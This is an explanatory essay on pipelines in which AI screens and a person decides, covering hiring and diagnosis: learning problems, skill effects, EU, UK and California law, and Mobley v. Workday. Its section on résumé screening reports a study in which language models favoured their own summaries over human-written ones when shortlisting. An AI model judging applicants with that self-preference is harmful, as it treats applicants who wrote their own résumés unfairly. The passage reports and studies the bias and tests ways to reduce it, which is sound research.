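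These hiring rates also involve selective labels, because the researchers had results only for applicants the firm interviewed. They estimated the rest from similar applicants, which works if the recruiters had no relevant information missing from the data. Applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, and those strict recruiters chose did no better than those lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that the recruiters weren't spotting talent that the data missed.

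The firm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower with the exploring software than with the ordinary software. The working-paper version, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), reports that the exploring software learned better in simulations where the quality of applicants changed. Exploring would help a firm less if the quality of its applicants rarely changed.

### When two stages share one result

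A company usually gets one result for two decisions. If a new hire does badly, the software may have drawn up a weak shortlist, or the manager may have chosen badly from a strong one. Puranam, writing on organization design, calls learning "coupled" when the feedback one party gets depends on what the other did. One example is a report on a company's shares that an analyst and an algorithm write together. They could get separate comments on their parts or a single verdict on the whole. With a single verdict, either may change something that was working, which researchers call superstitious learning.

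The sequence causes a further problem even when each party gets its own feedback. Christensen and Knudsen found that stages in series limit what people can learn, because the first stage determines which cases reach the second. In the hiring example, the manager practises on a pool in which one person in three is suitable and never sees the 730 people the AI rejected. If the company later dropped the software, the manager would have to judge a pool in which one in ten is suitable, with no experience of doing so.

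The AI's feedback is incomplete as well. The AI passes 90 suitable people, and the manager rejects 18 of them. If the company retrains the AI on the manager's approvals, those 18 count as mistakes and the AI learns to reject people like them. Its errors then overlap more with the manager's, which makes the second stage a weaker check. Li and colleagues' software has some of this weakness, because it learns from whom the firm hired. For the few employees with performance ratings, though, its predictions matched the ratings better than the predictions of a model trained to copy the recruiters.

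Even an ensemble, in which both parties judge every applicant, wouldn't show how the people the company rejected would have performed.

### Never finding out who is better

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine and tries to work out which of them is more accurate. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor chooses what seems best for each patient, but only finds out whether the machine was right if the biopsy takes place.

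Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose a better machine flags 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it, and a worse one flags 70% and 30%. The doctor doesn't know which kind the hospital has bought. After each biopsy that the machine recommended, the doctor revises the odds that it is the better kind:

after a correct flag: new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.29 times the old odds

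after a false alarm: new odds = old odds × (0.1 ÷ 0.3), or about a third of the old odds

Suppose the machine is in fact the better one, and 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. It flags 90 of them, along with 90 healthy patients. A doctor who trusts the machine orders biopsies only for these 180 and finds that half the flags were false alarms. Each pair of one correct flag and one false alarm more than halves the doctor's odds that the machine is the better one, so the doctor soon stops trusting it. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but the doctor never counts them in its favour because they don't get biopsies.

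The doctor then relies on personal judgment again and orders biopsies for some patients the machine has cleared. Many of these biopsies show that the machine was right, so the doctor's trust recovers and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the condition is rare enough, the doctor's belief that the machine is better rises and falls forever. If the condition is more common, the doctor eventually recognizes that the machine is better.

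The risk of mistaking a worse machine for the better one is greatest when the condition is common. If 800 of 1,000 patients have it, the worse machine correctly flags 560 and raises only 60 false alarms. A trusting doctor never sees the 240 patients it missed and becomes increasingly certain that it is the better machine. The doctor's belief eventually settles, but it can settle on the wrong answer. A sceptical doctor would have checked some of the missed patients and might have discovered that the machine was worse.

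The model assumes that the doctor ignores how often the machine flags patients. In the first example, the better machine flags 18% of patients and the worse one would flag 34%, so a statistician could tell them apart without any biopsies. But in a real hospital, nobody would know those rates in advance.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) points out that when staff keep overruling software, the cause may be how they get to see results, rather than the dislike of algorithms that managers often blame. If so, following up some of the cases on which nobody acted will help more than telling staff to trust the software.

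### Applicants who know what the AI likes

Applicants also adapt to the first stage. Many abandon AI interviews, as happened at micro1, while others use AI to write their applications. Using AI may help them more than it should if a similar model evaluates those applications.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use and had several models each write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé. Each model then compared its summary with the original and chose the stronger one. After adjusting for features of the text such as length and tone, the researchers measured a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. This is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model chose its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the original in the other 9.

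Better writing might still explain some of that, because measures of length and tone don't fully capture quality. But the three models compared with human judges also tended to choose their own summaries when the judges preferred the original. It is less clear whether the models favour their own work over other models' work. That bias was weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. An applicant probably gains more from using any strong model than from guessing which one the employer has.

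Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, with two versions of each résumé, and the model chose four of the ten. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, and the advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants don't compete against another version of themselves, so the size of the effect in an actual company is uncertain.

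Once applicants know about the preference, the filter can become less useful. Suppose that in the 1,000-applicant example, rewriting a résumé with AI raises an unsuitable person's chance of passing from 20% to 30% but leaves a suitable person's at 90%. If everyone does it, the AI passes 360 people instead of 270, the human reviews cost $1,800 more, and 27 unsuitable people get through both stages instead of 18. If only some applicants do it and the shortlist has a fixed length, suitable people who wrote their own résumés may lose their places.

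Xu and colleagues warn of lock-in, in which the style that the leading models rate highest becomes dominant among applicants. They didn't test this over repeated rounds, but selective labels make it plausible. A company that retrained its software on successful employees would find that most had AI-written résumés, partly because it had rejected so many of the other applicants.

Telling the models to ignore who had written each summary reduced the bias from 79% to 30% in one model but only from 72% to 60% in another. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to between 23% and 30%. But the small models may be poor judges of applicants, and the test measured only bias, not whether the vote chose better people.

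### What happens to people's skills

Staff who use AI may become better or worse at doing the work without it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, studied 576 medical trainees who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The AI outlined a suspicious spot and estimated the chance it was malignant. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans. In the first experiment, 336 trainees had the AI during a 25-minute training session, the test, both or neither. The researchers also calculated how accurate a majority vote of three trainees from the same group would have been.

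| When trainees had the AI | Average trainee's accuracy | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Training with the AI made people more accurate even when they took the test without it. The AI alone scored 83.3%, and a majority vote among three trainees who had it throughout would have corrected some of its mistakes. Trainees who had it only during training gained little from voting because they tended to make the same errors. Those who had it only during the test missed about 29% of cancers, compared with 21% for those who never had it, but their overall accuracy rose because they raised far fewer false alarms.

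In the second experiment, some trainees had the AI for the first 15 scans and did the next 15 without it. On those later scans they scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI. They had evidently learned something, although the test came immediately afterwards and prizes for the top performers gave them a reason to pay attention.

He and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite. Students who got complete answers to mathematics problems from GPT did worse once they lost access to it. The results may differ because the trainees still had to examine each scan and make a diagnosis. A manager who reads only the AI's shortlist can't learn from the rejected applications in this way.

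*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose a hospital could measure a doctor's accuracy on the hundredth case under four different histories.

| AI on the first 99 cases | AI on the hundredth case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 73% |
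| Yes | No | 66% |

The AI's immediate effect is a gain of 6 points, from 70% to 76%. Habituation, the effect of having used the AI before, reduces that gain by 3 points. The global effect, which compares always having the AI with never having it, is therefore a gain of 3 points. The skilling effect is a loss of 4 points, because a doctor who loses the AI after 99 cases does worse than one who never had it. A short trial would measure only the immediate gain. By this definition of the skilling effect, the trainees who lost the AI halfway through had one of about +10 points.

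Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. Some trials switch the AI on and off from case to case, but then the people deciding the cases without AI have already been influenced by it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the AI throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their design assumes that the software stays the same during the trial. If a company retrained its filter on new hires halfway through, it couldn't easily tell whether the staff or the software had changed.

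## Who has decided, in law, when an AI screens and a person signs?

Many rules on automated decisions apply only when no person took part, and a person always takes part in an AI-to-human sequence. In the example with one vacancy and two thousand applications, the software rejects 1,970 people without human involvement, then a manager chooses whom to hire from the remaining 30 and signs the offer. If the decision is who gets the job, a person made it. Much of the legal argument is about whether each rejection by the software counts as a separate decision.

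### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene.

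A company can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision, and who considers all the relevant data.

The SCHUFA case was harder because the automated step and the human step took place in different companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the details or their weights. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

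The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), did not accept that the partners' role put SCHUFA outside Article 22. The article applies when there is a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was plainly automated. Its effect was significant because lenders "draw strongly" on the result, and the German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. So the score was itself a decision, even though a bank made another one afterwards.

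The judges also worried that if they treated the score as mere preparation, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the reasoning behind the score, because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly", and agreement between scores and decisions is an uncertain measure of influence. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, the loan officers look only at the score. At the other, they judge the file before seeing the score and refuse the same 95. The refusal rates are identical, but the score determines the decision only at the first bank. To show that its managers really decide, an employer would need a record of what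 they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

In the hiring example, everyone below the cut-off is rejected, so the software affects the outcome even more than SCHUFA's score did. An employer that runs such a filter itself would probably fall under Article 22 even without the SCHUFA ruling, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The ruling matters more when an outside firm supplies scores and recruiters almost never call anyone with a low one. But SCHUFA was a "controller", a body that decides for itself why and how to use people's data. A vendor that handles applications purely on an employer's instructions usually isn't one, so the duties would fall on the employer.

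The filter may still be legal. The 2018 guidelines describe a business with tens of thousands of applications, which may need fully automated sifting before it can form a shortlist and offer anyone a contract. The case is weaker for two thousand applications, which a person could read in about 100 hours at three minutes each. If the exception applies, rejected applicants can still ask for a person to review the decision.

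### How much involvement is enough

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, with narrow exceptions, whether or not a person signs at the end. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires the employer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

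Article 14 requires that a person be able to overrule the filter, but it doesn't require anyone to read the 1,970 applications the filter removed. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So the legislators knew how to require a human check of every case but chose not to for hiring.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment.

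In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so an organization can generally make automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, as long as it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most employers, the definition mainly determines whether rejected applicants get those safeguards, and much less often whether the filter is allowed.

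California's privacy regulations are the most specific. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making on significant matters, including hiring. A person's involvement counts only if that person:

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output
- reviews the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision on that basis

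The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Where nobody meets all three conditions, employers must notify applicants beforehand, and applicants can ask how the tool reached its result. Applicants can often opt out too, but an employer doesn't have to offer this if it uses the tool only to judge whether people can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

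If a company tried to satisfy these tests by having the manager approve all 1,970 rejections at ten seconds each, the manager would have time to see a score and click, but hardly any to consider "other relevant information". The approvals would still take about five and a half hours, and reading the rejections properly would use up almost all the time the filter was supposed to save.

### The case against Workday

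US discrimination law has no comparable test of human involvement. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it to. *Mobley v. Workday* is about who is responsible when the practice is a vendor's software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One application went in at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50. He sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its software had screened him out before he could reach an interview. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims continue. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be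 liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does that work with people or with software.

Lin used the example of a spreadsheet to explain the limits of this theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because its program took no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that Workday's tools took part in the decision. A rule the employer wrote, such as a required licence, could also have led to an overnight rejection, and that would be closer to the spreadsheet example.

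At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the vendor weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA. Neither court wanted to let two companies avoid responsibility for a decision by dividing it between them. But Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally or was an employment agency.

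Workday later argued that its software didn't recommend anybody, because it couldn't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. An applicant whom the software rated "low" could qualify for the collective, as long as the employer received the rating. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice don't need to show that they would have got the job. The case can therefore include people whose applications a recruiter read alongside the low rating, as well as people whom no employer looked at.

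The 2025 order allowed applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under this law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. Workday has also argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts share that position, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let the company appeal before the case ends, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

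In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups that could include millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that customers configure its tools differently, that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

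Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good reason not to rely on individual stories, but it doesn't rule out age discrimination. Because most applications fail anyway, a tool could cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 6% to 3%, and nearly all older applicants would still report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. The court would need interview rates by age, but the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages.

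A 2025 executive order tells agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Chang, 2026). The federal government is therefore unlikely to bring many such cases itself, but private suits can continue.

The table applies each test to the hiring example. The entries are predictions, since much depends on how the manager actually works.

| Rule | The 1,970 whom the filter removed | The 30 whom the manager considered |
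|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decision, which needs an exception | Human decision, unless the manager nearly always follows the AI's ranking |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Someone must be able to overrule the filter, but needn't read each application | Same |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement, so the safeguards apply | Human decision if the manager's part is meaningful |
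| California privacy regulations | No human involvement, so applicants get notice and access | Human decision if the manager meets all three conditions |
| Theory in *Mobley* | Vendor may be liable if the filter has an unlawful disparate impact | Vendor may be liable if its ratings have one |

### Does a required reviewer protect anyone?

Ben Green, who worked with Chen on the risk-score experiments with online workers, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the job the policies give them, as experiments on over-reliance suggest. Green also argued that requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output, and when something goes wrong, that person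 takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system and the company that built it.

Green wrote about government, but an employer can point to a manager's signature in the same way. The UK and California definitions give companies a reason to add a reviewer, because applicants lose safeguards once a person is sufficiently involved. If a regulator accepted the manager's ten-second approvals as meaningful, the company could remove those safeguards for 1,970 people with less than a day of the manager's work, probably without correcting any mistakes.

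Green would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Private employers have no equivalent of this public review, though a regulator could still ask them for the evidence.

The best reply to Green is that a human reviewer can consider more than the file the software screened. A rejected applicant who asks for a review can supply facts the software never had, such as that they spent a two-year gap on their résumé caring for a parent, or explain a foreign qualification the software didn't recognize. The reviewer then has a reason to reach a different answer, which people in the experiments on over-reliance often lacked.

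Requests for review also help reviewers find the mistakes. Suppose the manager would have wanted to interview 40 of the 1,970 rejected applicants. A random sample of 117 rejected applications would contain two or three of them. If half of those 40 asked for a review, along with 5% of the others, reviewers would also see about 117 applications, but 20 would be from people worth interviewing. A reviewer who recognized 80% of those and wrongly reinstated 10% of the rest would recover 16 good candidates and add about 10 weak ones.

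These figures assume that suitable people are much more likely to complain than unsuitable ones, which may be optimistic. Confident people complain too, and some applicants will have AI write a persuasive appeal. But even if appeals improved accuracy only slightly, a person who has lost a job opportunity or a loan has an interest in hearing from somebody who can explain the outcome and change it. Green's evidence is a strong reason not to make a manager sign the AI's results, but a much weaker reason not to let applicants challenge them.

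### What a reviewer needs

A right to review is of little use if the review comes too late. If there is only one vacancy, the company has to tell rejected applicants about the decision and the software's part in it before filling the job. The reviewer also needs working time. If each of 117 requests takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 39 hours, and a manager expected to fit them in between meetings will end up confirming the software's answer.

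The reviewer also needs the application and whatever the applicant has added, because a score alone gives no grounds for disagreement. It helps to know where the software tends to make mistakes, for instance with career changers or unusual job titles. Even a reviewer with formal authority to overrule the software will rarely use it if agreeing takes one click but reinstating someone takes a written justification and a director's approval.

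A record of overrides shows whether the review is working. If 2% of rejections are mistakes and a reviewer reads 500 of them, about 10 should be wrong. A reviewer who reinstates nobody is either missing the mistakes or not really looking. But a reviewer who overrides often may be reinstating the wrong people. To test for this, the company could add to the rejections a few applications that experienced recruiters have judged to be strong and see whether the reviewer reinstates them.

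Keeping such a record carries a legal risk for the company, because evidence that managers follow the software 99% of the time could bring a score within the SCHUFA ruling. Some employers may therefore prefer not to keep count, but the law can remove that choice. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations, which are separate from its privacy regulations, have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The AI Act will require employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

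### If the AI has the last word

Now suppose the manager picks five of the two thousand applicants, the software ranks them, and the company automatically offers the job to whoever ranks first. If the decision right belongs to whoever acts last, it belongs to the software here.

The manager's earlier part probably wouldn't count as human involvement in choosing among the five. It clearly wouldn't in California, where a person has to review the output, which can't happen before the output exists. The UK wording is looser, but the manager still had no part in picking the winner. Under Article 22, the Court of Justice's broad reading of "decision" suggests that the ranking counts as a decision. The AI Act doesn't forbid this order, but somebody would need the power to disregard the ranking, so the company would still need a person after the software.

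The other 1,995 applicants get much less from these rules. A person passed them over, so their rejection doesn't count as an automated decision, even if the manager never opened their applications. Someone the manager never thought of can't ask for a human review, despite getting less consideration than someone the software scored and rejected, who can. Ordinary discrimination law still protects both.

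Lin's spreadsheet is relevant again if the manager writes instructions instead of naming people. She excluded from the age group anyone whom the software screened using only criteria the employer had chosen. A program that checks for a nursing licence applies such a criterion without adding any judgment. But software has to interpret an instruction like "someone who can take over the German accounts within a month", and the vaguer the instruction, the more the software takes part in the decision.

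It is less clear who would be liable when an employer screens applications with a general-purpose chatbot. Workday sells tools built for hiring, so its customers plausibly delegated a hiring function to it. An employer that pastes applications into a chatbot has also delegated that function, but to a company that may never have offered to perform it. Lin's orders don't settle whether that company would be the employer's agent or only a toolmaker, like a company that makes spreadsheet software.
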